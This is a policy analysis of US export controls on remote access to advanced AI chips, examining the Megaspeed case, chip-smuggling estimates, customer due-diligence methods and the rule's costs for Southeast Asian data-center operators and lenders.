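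Despite that support, the House bill had passed only the House by mid-November. Both versions went to the Senate Banking Committee, and the House bill was still there in June. Any bill that has not passed both chambers lapses when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Senators could still attach the text to a larger bill in December. Otherwise, Lawler or another member will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which begins before the comment period on BIS's rule closes.

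If passed, the bill would be harder to reverse than a BIS rule, but an administration that wanted better relations with China could leave the power unused. Other Senate proposals would constrain the administration more directly. According to ABC News, one would let Congress review licenses for selling advanced AI chips to China, and another would ask the Commerce Department to track chips to keep them out of unauthorized places. The first concerns sales, so it might not cover a license to rent out chips in Osaka.

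### The two questions underneath

Much of this disagreement depends on whether checks can reveal who is really using the chips. The government has a good case for requiring them if an operator can usually trace a tenant to its parent company in Shenzhen. But if a front company with decent paperwork can usually get through, the checks will burden honest companies while determined evaders keep renting. The Remote Access Security Act would not remove this problem, because licensing remote access does little when the operator doesn't know who is logging in.

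People also disagree about whether the burden is proportionate. Those who think a developer's rented cluster might help to build a weapon will accept a lot of paperwork and some lost sales to prevent it, while those who expect the developer to get its computing power from Virginia or Huawei instead will accept much less. China would object even if the rule did prevent weapons work and developers had no other source of computing power, because it denies that Washington should decide who may rent a computer in Malaysia.

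## Can sellers and operators tell who is really using the chips?

### Megaspeed

Much of the public evidence concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud-computing firm that became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. US investigators suspect that it helped restricted chips reach China. Megaspeed has reportedly acquired between $4.6 billion and $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware since 2023, including more than 136,000 chips (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*, 2026).

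Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that Megaspeed won Nvidia's "stamp of approval" within four days of its creation in 2023. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), a Reuters profile, traces the legal entity to 2015, when its name was 7Road International. 7Road is also the name of a Chinese games company, so a search for the old name would have given Nvidia a reason to ask about earlier owners. Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, followed corporate records through a network of companies to past Chinese state investment. Such investment is a reason to check who owns a company now, though it doesn't make the company a restricted customer.

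On paper, Swiftdata, a Singapore company formed in October 2023, now owns all of Megaspeed, and both firms list the same two Singapore citizens as their only officers. If Swiftdata has no parent company, Megaspeed is not a restricted customer, because its headquarters and ultimate parent are both in Singapore. Swiftdata was formed in the same month that BIS published its ownership test for chip buyers. That may be a coincidence, but a seller who noticed it should have asked who owned Megaspeed before Swiftdata did.

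It is harder to tell from the records who ran the company. Alice Huang stopped being managing director in late 2023, according to AsiaOne, but US agents interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia's lawyer told a White House official she was "not as important" in Megaspeed as she made out. A seller that relied on the list of officers could easily have been wrong about who was in charge.

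Megaspeed's accounts also leave unclear how it financed its chips. Its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, but its cash flow statement shows only $844,555 spent on investing activities in 2024. Suppliers may have sold it the chips on credit, or a customer may have paid for them. Megaspeed may also have booked them as stock for resale, in which case the spending would appear elsewhere in the accounts. None of these is improper in itself. But if a Chinese developer supplied the money, BIS could argue that the developer was the real buyer, so a careful seller would have wanted to know where the money came from.

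Nvidia sent teams to Megaspeed's data centers in Malaysia, and they reported no evidence to support the claims of diversion, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026). Some of the equipment was still in boxes awaiting installation, and Megaspeed appeared unwilling to let the teams inspect all of it. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then halted shipments.

The visits therefore produced a warning, and Nvidia acted on it, but only after selling to Megaspeed for about two years. It is unclear how much Nvidia's own checks contributed to that decision. The Commerce Department had opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, a month before Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Teter has told lawmakers that the authorities first asked for records in late 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S.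 Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). If so, Nvidia had a strong reason for suspicion about six months before it stopped selling to Megaspeed.

Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg finding that Megaspeed still imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cutoff. Some may already have been on order, and others may have come from server makers or distributors that were not applying Nvidia's list. A chip maker that drops a customer has to make sure that its server makers and distributors drop the customer too.

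In November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. BIS did not assert in the listing that any diversion took place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). As of December 1 there were no public charges or court filings, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). It says it cooperated with US inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

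The most damaging public evidence comes from reports of chips in Shanghai. Bloomberg reports that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a data center there linked to Alice Huang. At a Senate hearing in December, Elizabeth Warren cited reports that chips supplied to Megaspeed had turned up in the city. If those reports are right, somebody diverted the chips, but investigators would still have to match them to Megaspeed's purchases and find out who moved them.

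### What Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate

Jensen Huang, who is not related to Alice Huang, submitted a written statement for the Senate hearing on December 3. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) wrote, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." He also wrote that he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was passing or would pass them to China.

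Both statements are about belief, but under the EAR, awareness of a high probability is enough to count as knowledge. Even if Huang's testimony was sincere, it doesn't settle whether Nvidia knew enough to need a license. His personal relationship with Alice Huang matters because a chief executive with such a tie to a customer should not decide whether that customer passes the company's checks. According to IANS, Huang said he learned later that Teter had decided to stop sales.

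Huang told the committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written statement, he said that smuggling is too complex for any company to stop alone and that industry and government have to work together.

This claim is partly self-serving, since it spreads the blame, but it is probably also true. Nvidia sells most of its chips to companies that build them into servers, and it has no power to search a warehouse or subpoena a bank. But it needs no government help to check a new customer's former name and ask how the customer is paying for its chips, so these limits are a poor excuse for a four-day approval.

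Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, as well as a board committee to oversee national security and export controls. Its chief security officer will report directly to Huang. Any improvement in the checks will depend on whether those people can refuse a large sale, which the testimony does not establish.

### The 1.5-gigawatt estimate

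If SemiAnalysis is right, Megaspeed would be only part of the problem. According to Nanos and colleagues, the firm's data indicate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity ended up in China. If 3,000 H100s need about four megawatts, 1.5 gigawatts would run roughly 1.1 million of them, or perhaps 750,000 newer chips at two kilowatts each. On the same assumptions, Megaspeed's 136,000 chips would draw about 0.2 to 0.3 gigawatts, at most a fifth of the total even if every one had gone to China.

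The article supports the estimate with trade statistics. Taiwan, where factories make most of these chips and many of the servers, records exports by destination, while China records imports by where they were made. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan. Comparing the two sets of figures gives an idea of how much reaches China through other countries. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China.

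Nanos and colleagues concede that much of this could be innocent. Import and export figures never match exactly, and those for trade between the United States and Taiwan don't match either. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China and which manufacturers do make for Chinese buyers.

The article argues that ordinary servers are too cheap to explain the figures. The average value per unit in the Indonesian and Malaysian trade is $350,000 to $450,000, even with cheaper machines included. That is about the price of a server with eight advanced chips. The average rose sharply in 2026, which the article treats as a sign that AI servers had become a larger part of the trade.

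This is good evidence that many expensive AI servers reached China through Southeast Asia, but it doesn't identify the chips inside them. Customs officers might count a full rack of ordinary machines as one unit, which would raise the average price. Licensed sales could also widen the overall gap. Since January 2026 BIS has been able to approve H200s for China case by case, and China would record a Taiwanese-made server as Taiwanese even if it arrived from the United States. Such sales would not explain the trade through Malaysia.

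The public figures also seem too small to account for 1.5 gigawatts. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of trade in 2026. At the roughly $35,000 per chip that Megaspeed reportedly paid, that would buy a little over 300,000 chips, drawing 0.4 to 0.6 gigawatts. The rest of SemiAnalysis's estimate must come from earlier years or from its private sources. Outsiders cannot easily check the estimate, and SemiAnalysis profits from attention to it because it sells data on chip shipments to subscribers. Those subscribers, however, have good reason to want accurate numbers.

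An earlier estimate makes large-scale smuggling more plausible but doesn't confirm the total. Grunewald and Fist, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reports on purchases by institutions that American exporters may not supply without a license. The true total is unlikely to be trivial, but the difference between 0.5 and 1.5 gigawatts is large, and the public evidence can't resolve it.

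### Two prosecutions

Criminal cases show in more detail how checks fail. According to the joint statement from the Commerce and Justice Departments, the Trump administration has charged 17 defendants in six investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors.

In Texas, businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, using false paperwork about the goods and their destination. More than $50 million for the scheme came from China by wire transfer.

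A supplier that checked only the buyer's registration would have found an American company, and a sale within the United States does not normally need an export license. The payments were a better clue. A small firm that suddenly buys chips worth many times its usual turnover should have to explain where the money comes from. But the supplier might see only a transfer from an American bank account, and the bank, which sees the money arriving from China, knows little about chips. Nobody can connect the purchase to the money from China unless the supplier and the bank, or an investigator, combine the information.

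In the second case, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people in March 2026, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with conspiring to divert servers to China. The indictment describes about $2.5 billion of sales to a company in Southeast Asia that allegedly passed many of the machines on. This case casts more doubt on inspections than the first, because prosecutors allege that the defendants supplied false documents and had dummy equipment in place when inspectors came. Supermicro was not a defendant.

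If the allegations are accurate, the buyer had papers, a building and what looked like servers, so more documents of the same kind would not have helped. An inspector would have had to test the machines or choose, without warning, which ones to see.

We cannot estimate from these cases how often checks work. Prosecutors can only bring cases they discover, so schemes that went undetected are missing. The cases also leave out buyers whom sellers turned away after a suspicious answer, because news outlets rarely report refused sales.

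### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Nearly all of this evidence concerns chips that were physically moved to China. The data-center control mainly covers chips that stay in places like Johor or Osaka while someone in Hangzhou uses them remotely. We therefore can't judge from the amount of smuggling whether operators can identify their tenants. Even perfect tenant checks would not prevent people from smuggling chips out of a warehouse.

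Remote access and diversion are easy to confuse, as the case of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, shows. Speedmatrix reportedly ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Malaysia. If that is all that happened, the chips were where they were supposed to be, and the question is whether the service needed a license. AFP's *Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Malaysia was also investigating Speedmatrix for possible diversion, which would mean that chips had been moved elsewhere. Investigators would need customer records to prove that Speedmatrix provided remote access, but to prove diversion they would need the missing chips.

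There is much less evidence about hidden remote users, because before November 2026 a Chinese company could usually rent chips abroad under its own name and had little reason to hide. The number of Chinese tenants that operators knew about before the rule is therefore a very poor guide to how many they will miss now. Some tenants will leave or apply for licenses, but those that stay and conceal their ownership will be harder to find than the tenants of 2025.

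The smuggling cases show that some intermediaries will lie for enough money, and a front company that rents chips has an easier job than a smuggler because it needs no false customs forms or warehouse. But unlike a smuggler, who is finished once the goods arrive, a hidden tenant has to keep paying and logging in for months. This gives the operator many chances to notice something and cut off the service.

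### Ownership databases

Commercial databases combine company registers from many countries, and a search takes minutes. They are good at finding a declared parent company. If a Kuala Lumpur software company names its Shenzhen owner in its filed accounts, a search will probably find the owner. This check alone should catch many honest customers that have never thought about American export law.

They are much worse at finding an owner who does not want to be found. A database contains only what companies have filed, so a nominee shareholder (someone who holds shares on behalf of another person) looks like any other shareholder. Singapore requires companies to identify the people who control them, generally those with more than 25 percent, in a register that only public authorities can see, so a seller checking Swiftdata could not use it. Giving sellers access, or letting them ask the Singaporean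 authorities whether a declared owner matches the register, would be a real improvement. Companies can lie in a government register too, though doing so exposes them to penalties in Singapore as well as in the United States.

### Usage records

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require computing providers to identify customers above a threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers. They argued that this would allow more precise controls than restricting chip sales, because a provider can limit how much computing a customer gets and suspend access at any time. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and colleagues, develops the idea and examines what a provider can learn without reading its customers' data.

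A data-center operator can learn quite a lot about how a customer is using its chips. It already records how many chips the customer uses and for how long, for billing, and it can also measure power use and network traffic. A large training run usually keeps thousands of chips busy day and night, constantly exchanging data, while a chatbot's load rises and falls with the number of people using it. An operator could therefore notice that a supposed animation studio seems to be training a language model, and ask why.

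Usage patterns don't identify a parent company, however. An animation studio in Tokyo and a developer in Hangzhou would produce much the same pattern if they trained the same model. Login addresses may help, but a customer can connect through another country, and some Chinese companies have engineers in Singapore. It is also not easy to spot a finished model being sent out, because the transfer is unremarkable in a busy data center. A model with a trillion parameters stored at eight bits each takes up one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit connection can send in about 13 minutes.

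Usage records are most useful when the operator compares them with other information. For instance, three tenants with different owners might share a payment account and run parts of the same job. The operator can then ask each tenant the same questions and check whether the answers are consistent. Both papers explain what providers could do, but neither tested a provider against customers who were trying to deceive it, so it is still unknown how many front companies such monitoring would catch.

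### Fleet Intelligence and chip location

Nvidia's technical measure against smuggling is Fleet Intelligence, which Huang told the Senate the company has developed and deployed. Mollman says it helps identify where chips are. It appears to have come from the optional monitoring software Nvidia described in December 2025, which customers install themselves and which could report location, among other things.

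Brass and Aarne, in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), explain how a location check can work. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures the delay. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within five milliseconds, the round trip was at most 1,000 kilometers, so the chip is no more than 500 kilometers away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds.

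A smuggler can add delay to make the chip look farther away but can't make the signal go faster, so a chip in Shanghai can't pass for one in Johor as long as the key stays secret. The method doesn't need GPS. It is precise enough to tell distant countries apart, but it would be less useful near a border.

A smuggler can decline to install optional software or keep the chips off the public internet. But if sellers made regular responses from the chips a condition of sale, a seller that shipped 10,000 chips to Johor and received responses from only 7,000 would know which serial numbers to ask about. An inspector could go straight to the other 3,000, though some would be broken or still in boxes, as at Megaspeed.

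Location checks don't help against remote use. If a developer in Hangzhou rents a chip in Johor through two resellers, the chip will pass every check because it is in Johor. The checks should make smuggling harder, and they may push some buyers toward renting instead.

### What banks have learned

Banks have had to identify their customers for decades. Their record is the closest thing to a long-term test of this kind of requirement, and it is not very encouraging.

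The best test involved firms that set up companies for clients. Under international standards, these firms have similar duties to identify their customers. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and sent about 7,400 emails to some 3,700 of these firms in more than 180 countries, asking for companies that nobody could trace to them. In 48 percent of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent it asked for no identity documents at all. Firms were no more likely to comply when reminded of the rules, and noticeably less likely when offered extra money.

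A reseller of computing power is in a similar position, because it earns money from each customer and can lose business by asking too many questions. The rule gives it one incentive that the company-formation firms mostly lacked, since its supplier can refuse to send more chips. But the finding on reminders suggests that a clause telling resellers to comply is unlikely to do much, so an operator should ask for the documents and read them.

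Large banks with compliance departments have failed too. TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States in October 2024 after leaving 92 percent of its transaction volume outside automated monitoring for more than six years. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze well under 1 percent of the criminal money that passes through the financial system, probably about 0.2 percent. Most criminal money seems to get past banks' checks, although the estimate understates their effect because it leaves out criminals who never managed to open an account.

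Customer checks should be easier in computing than in banking. A bank may have millions of customers and can't investigate each one, but few tenants need more than 757 H100s, so an operator can spend weeks on each one that does. A cluster of a thousand chips also stays in one building and takes time to replace, whereas money can pass through five countries in a day.

Banks have a large advantage, though, because they can report a suspicious customer to the government with legal protection, and the government can combine reports from several banks. An operator in Johor has no equivalent channel for comparing its tenants with those of an operator in Osaka, so each sees only its own part of a customer's business. If checks on computing turn out to work better than checks on money, it will probably be because computing has so few large customers, and that advantage shrinks once resellers divide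 the capacity among hundreds of accounts.

### Findings that would settle the question

The obvious way to check Megaspeed is to look for the chips. Nvidia and the server makers should have the serial numbers of what they shipped, and an independent inspector could check a random sample of the 136,000 chips. If at least 1 percent were missing, the inspector would have less than a 5 percent chance of finding all of 300 randomly chosen chips in place. The inspector would have to arrive without notice and make each chip sign a message, because a label on a box can be false. Megaspeed's own census could provide this evidence if the law firm lets investigators choose the sample and publishes the result.

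The 1.5-gigawatt estimate lacks model numbers. Customs declarations for individual shipments may identify the server, and with enough of them, investigators could separate restricted chips from ordinary machines and licensed sales. SemiAnalysis could also publish how it derived the estimate, including how many chips it assigns to each route and year.

Measuring how often operators miss hidden tenants requires an experiment. BIS or a university could copy the method of *Global Shell Games* and have invented companies ask operators for 1,000 H100s each. Some companies would have a Chinese parent that a registry search reveals, others would have a Chinese parent hidden behind a nominee or a reseller, and a control group would have no Chinese connection. The researchers would then count how many operators found the parent before granting access, and how many turned away the harmless companies.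 If operators caught nearly all the parents listed in registries and almost none of the hidden ones, the checks would only be distinguishing among honest customers, and front companies would still have access to the chips.

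## What compliance costs and who bears it

Checking who owns a large tenant costs an operator very little compared with the tenant's rent. Waiting for a license or losing the tenant costs far more. Together, these two account for nearly all the losses that news outlets reported in the rule's first weeks.

### Doing the checks

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, federal agencies estimate how much time the public will spend supplying the information they require. In earlier chip rules, BIS estimated that a license application takes about half an hour. That estimate is plausible if the applicant only has to enter facts it already has, but tracing the owners of a tenant like the software company in Kuala Lumpur could take weeks.

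Due diligence on a large customer costs little compared with the rent that customer pays. In *AI*, the investment newsletter writer Parekh (2026) put the recent market rent for Nvidia's H200, which has the same total processing performance (TPP) as an H100, at $6.53 an hour. At that rate, a tenant with 1,000 H200s pays about $57 million a year. If lawyers spend 100 hours checking the tenant's ownership at $500 an hour, the work costs $50,000, or less than 0.1 percent of a year's rent.

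A due diligence check takes a larger share of the earnings from a small customer, especially for a reseller. A customer with eight H200s pays about $458,000 a year at the same rate. If the reseller keeps a tenth of that, it earns about $46,000, and a $5,000 check takes more than a tenth of that amount. The reseller may also have to fill in a different questionnaire for each operator it rents from.

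A company needs a database subscription, trained staff and legal advice however many customers it has, so smaller operators spend more per customer. To take invented numbers, a Malaysian operator that spends $500,000 a year on these and has 50 customers spends $10,000 on each. An American cloud company with 100,000 business customers could spend $20 million a year, which is only $200 for each. Large cloud companies also already have staff who screen customers for sanctions. But an operator with five big tenants may know them all well, whereas a large cloud company has to find the few accounts that need scrutiny among thousands.

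BIS probably did not have to study these costs or who bears them. The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires agencies to analyze how many rules affect small businesses, but it generally doesn't apply when an agency may skip advance public comment, as BIS could here. Even if the act applied, it would do little for a reseller in Johor, Malaysia, because it is meant to protect small businesses in the United States.

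Data-center operators will pass some of the compliance work on to their customers. Manoj Purush, a lawyer at Reed Smith in Singapore, expects operators to ask customers who will use the computing power and to require their help with license applications, according to AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters report.

### Waiting for a license

An operator that applies for a license in early December might not have an answer by the February deadline for existing Chinese tenants. BIS took an average of 38 days on the nearly 38,000 applications it handled in fiscal year 2023, which would be fast enough, but most of those were for simpler goods, and BIS has since slowed down. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of applications were stuck, and quoted an official who called the backlog the longest in more than 30 years. BIS has only about 500 to 600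 employees, who also write the rules and investigate violations. Hiring more would not remove every delay, because the Departments of State, Defense and Energy can review applications too.

Large orders of AI chips can take much longer than 38 days to authorize. The Trump administration announced plans for big chip sales to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in May 2025, and the Commerce Department authorized up to 35,000 advanced Blackwell chips for a leading company in each country that November. Those were unusual deals between governments, but a large Chinese tenant in Malaysia is also likely to get attention from senior officials.

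The new rule adds work even when no Chinese tenant is involved, because most shipments to the five high-risk countries now need a license. If BIS has the same few specialists review applications for a Japanese bank's servers in Johor and a Chinese developer's cluster in Osaka, each application will slow down the other. One executive told the Financial Times that there was no guidance on how to apply, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026).

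An operator waiting for 3,000 H200s forgoes about $14 million a month in rent at the market rate. It saves on electricity and may not have paid for the chips yet, but it still has to pay for the building and any power it has reserved. It may never recover all of the lost rent, since the chips will be older and face newer competitors by the time they arrive. Parekh expects large numbers of Nvidia's next-generation chips in 2027.

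### Halted servers and stalled loans

On November 26, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The New York Times independently reported the halt the same day. Dell and Supermicro told buyers in the four countries that Nvidia would not let them ship existing orders. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Nanos and colleagues credit the news to the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz, but The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) attributes it to the Financial Times.

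Some operators that signed Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, but the evidence is limited. CNBC found that resale listings of Nvidia chips had risen since BIS announced the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI, but listings don't show why the owners are selling or whether anyone will buy. Selling may also be difficult. A sale from an operator in Johor to another Malaysian company is a transfer within Malaysia, which generally needs a license. A sale to an American buyer would be exempt if the seller files the reports, but the buyer can probably expect a discount.

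The reports about loans are more detailed. Most go back to a Bloomberg article of November 25, which Faisal (2026) summarizes in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*. Reuters added two more projects in December, and *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026), a summary on the Chinese financial news site 中财网, mentions a loan in Thailand.

| Borrower | Location | Loan | Chinese customer named in the reports | What happened |
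|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | Malaysia | $6.6 billion | ByteDance | Some lenders held off, and two added an export-control clause |
| Zankore | Indonesia | Up to $3.1 billion | None | Banks stopped bringing in other lenders |
| PaleBlueDot | South Korea | About $600 million | Xiaohongshu | Lenders asked whether the project needs a license |
| Aolani | Singapore (headquarters) | $480 million | ByteDance | Several banks are reconsidering |
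| Digital Halo | Malaysia | $372 million | Alibaba | One bank declined to take part |
| Unnamed data center | Thailand | $300 million | None | One fund withdrew |

The Bridge, Aolani, Digital Halo and Thai loans add up to almost $7.8 billion, the total Faisal gives for four delayed loans. As of late November, nobody had reported a cancelled deal. Zankore, which the Indonesian telecom company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison is developing with Nokia and Nvidia, signed its loan agreement in September but has not drawn any money. Two of Reuters' sources said lenders may lean toward cancelling undrawn loans if the borrower can't get a license.

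The new clause in the Bridge loan could matter for longer than the delay. *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) names Citi and JPMorgan as the banks that added it. The clause makes the borrower responsible for complying with US export controls and could let the lenders declare a default if the borrower doesn't comply. An operator that overlooks a hidden Chinese tenant could therefore face a default long before BIS opens a case. This risk gives operators a stronger reason to check their tenants, but it also makes an honest mistake more damaging.

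Purush points out that losing a contract can cost an operator more than any exit fee. The operator may lose its main customer and still owe money for power, construction and interest. Nvidia may bear some of the loss too, because it has helped some customers borrow by offering guarantees and promising to rent computing power.

Asia-Pacific borrowers had raised $36.9 billion for data centers in 2026 by December 2, up 45 percent from 2025, according to Dealogic data cited by AsiaOne. Nearly all of that period came before the rule, so the figure is better evidence of how much business the rule could disrupt than of its effect on lending so far.

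### The $12.58 billion figure

SemiAnalysis tracks $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI does not list the projects or explain how the total was counted. The figure could be the value of rental contracts, the cost of the equipment or the size of the loans, which can differ greatly for the same project.

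The six loans in the table add up to about $11.5 billion, so the total is at least plausible in size, though the two numbers may be unrelated. Nanos and colleagues found $11 billion of suspicious server trade, which their article mentions right after the news of the halted shipments. That figure measures something else and doesn't confirm either number.

The loss also depends heavily on how much of the business is delayed rather than cancelled. If all $12.58 billion is future income that arrives six months late, the delay costs about $600 million at a discount rate of 10 percent a year. If customers have cancelled everything, the operators lose much more, but still less than $12.58 billion, because they no longer have to pay for the power and chips needed to earn it. If an American company rents out the same chips instead, part of the Malaysian operator's loss is that company's gain. Until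 SemiAnalysis publishes the breakdown, the $12.58 billion is best read as the amount of business in doubt.

### What caused the losses

In the loan cases with a Chinese customer, such as ByteDance, the lenders already know who the customer is. They worry that BIS may refuse a license to serve it, or take too long. The customer checks themselves therefore explain very little of the reported trouble, except that banks now ask for some of the same information and take time to read it.

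The halt in server shipments fits the five-country requirement best. A server maker without licenses for most of its Malaysian buyers has to stop shipping to those buyers, whoever their tenants are. According to SemiAnalysis, the deadline for goods already in transit when the rule took effect is December 21, presumably because the 30th day is a Saturday. If Nvidia is also holding back those goods, or servers for American companies in Malaysia, it is being more careful than the rule requires. Reports of the halt don't mention Brazil, although shipments there need the same licenses, perhaps because Brazil has fewer orders.

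Two of the loans help separate the causes. Zankore would need licenses for its chips in any case because it is in Indonesia. The reports name no Chinese customer for it, although its lenders are also asking about remote access. PaleBlueDot's project is in South Korea, where the five-country requirement doesn't apply. Its lenders are asking about the data-center control because the site is meant for Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. PaleBlueDot might not need a license if Xiaohongshu uses the chips only to recommend posts, so a proper check of the workload could save the loan.

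Alarm over smuggling accounts for an unknown share of the caution. Bridge used to supply Megaspeed, so a bank might have wanted extra protection when lending to it even without the new rule. S&P Global Ratings wrote on November 24 that operators and lenders would probably stay cautious even if the US reversed the rule the next day, because they had seen how far American policy can reach. If S&P is right, lending might not fully recover even if BIS approved every application promptly. According to Faisal, loan bankers in Singapore expect financing for AI chips in Southeast Asia to slow for six to twelve months.

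Falling chip rents are weaker evidence that the rule has caused damage. SemiAnalysis expects chips meant for Southeast Asia to go to the United States instead, which would push American rents down. But an index that Parekh cites shows rents for Nvidia's B300 falling from mid-October, a month before BIS announced the rule. SpaceX, which rents out AI chips on a large scale, has also cut its prices, but most of its leases are short, which gives it reasons unrelated to the rule to fill its machines quickly.

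### How the exclusion helps American companies

If an American and a Malaysian cloud company each order 3,000 H200s for Johor to serve only Japanese banks, the American company's supplier can ship without the five-country license as long as it files monthly reports. The Malaysian company's supplier has to wait for BIS. The American company can therefore promise its customers a date, and each month its rival waits gives it a chance to win $14 million of business. The Malaysian company could instead rent chips from the American one and resell access to them, but it would keep only a reseller's margin.

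Cloud companies from American allies such as Japan and Germany are also at a disadvantage when they build in Johor, because they need the same license as Malaysian companies.

The exclusion is much less useful for winning Chinese customers, because the data-center control also applies to American operators abroad. PaleBlueDot is based in California, but its lenders are still worried. An American company could, however, offer Chinese customers chips in Virginia, where the control apparently doesn't apply.

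BIS has a reasonable motive for treating American buyers differently, since US investigators can reach them more easily. But a buyer with an American address can still be dishonest, as the Texas smuggling case showed.

The effect on data-center landlords depends on whether they find new tenants. Garcia Herrero (2026) reports in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that landlords own 84 percent of data-center capacity in Southeast Asia, while the companies using the machines built the other 16 percent for themselves. A landlord that loses ByteDance might rent the space to Microsoft, which can get chips without the new license. A local cloud company that loses ByteDance can't replace it if it can't get chips for other customers.

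Garcia Herrero, chief Asia-Pacific economist at the French bank Natixis, expects operators with links to China to suffer most, because their tenants need licenses and the American exclusion doesn't cover them. That may be too simple for Bridge, one of her two main examples. Bridge is owned by Bain Capital, a Boston investment firm, so it might have an American ultimate parent, depending on how BIS treats investment funds. But a landlord usually doesn't buy the chips, and the exclusion won't help if the company that receives them and the company that uses them are both foreign.

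American investors will also bear part of the loss. US private equity firms own four of the region's ten largest data-center operators and are considering selling them, and buyers may now offer less. DayOne, ByteDance's largest supplier of data-center space, has put off listing its shares in the United States, according to 中财网.

Most operators do not publish their tenants' names, so it is hard to tell how many are exposed. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 percent of the working capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has links to China, based on known owners and tenants. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63 percent. Banks have lent $48 billion to Southeast Asian data centers in syndicated loans since 2023, and she traces only $3.6 billion of this to projects that get more than 80 percent of their revenue from China-linked business. She warns that this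 number is small partly because the data are scarce. Natixis is also one of Zankore's lenders, so it has a financial interest in the question.

### Weighing the costs against the benefit

BIS claims the rule will make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models that could help with weapons, espionage or cyberattacks. This benefit is hard to value in dollars, but the computing power at stake can be estimated. Garcia Herrero cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that power rented abroad makes up 23 percent of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32 percent in 2027. About two-thirds of the demand for this rented power falls on Southeast Asia, equal to roughly 15 percent of China's total computing power.

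The 23 percent is therefore the most that the data-center control could take away this year. The real effect will be smaller because some tenants will get licenses, some only run recommender systems, and others will stay under the threshold or move to Virginia. SemiAnalysis suggests that Chinese companies may also shift to training models at home and renting chips abroad to run them, which would save the scarce chips in China for training.

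A fair comparison of costs and benefits also has to treat the two license requirements separately. If most of the early cost comes from the five-country requirement, which is mainly meant to stop smuggling, weighing that cost against the benefit of limiting remote access makes little sense. BIS might be able to speed up licenses for Japanese banks in Johor without giving Chinese developers more computing power.

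Researchers could separate the effects by comparing four groups of operators that are not headquartered in the United States:

| | No large Chinese tenant | Large Chinese tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Neither requirement | Data-center control |
| Malaysia | Five-country requirement | Both requirements |

If Japanese operators with large Chinese tenants lose much more business than those without, the data-center control is the likely cause. If Malaysian operators without Chinese tenants also lose business, the cause must be the five-country license requirement or general alarm about Malaysia. American-owned operators in Malaysia with no Chinese tenants would help distinguish between these two causes, since they face the alarm but not the license requirement.

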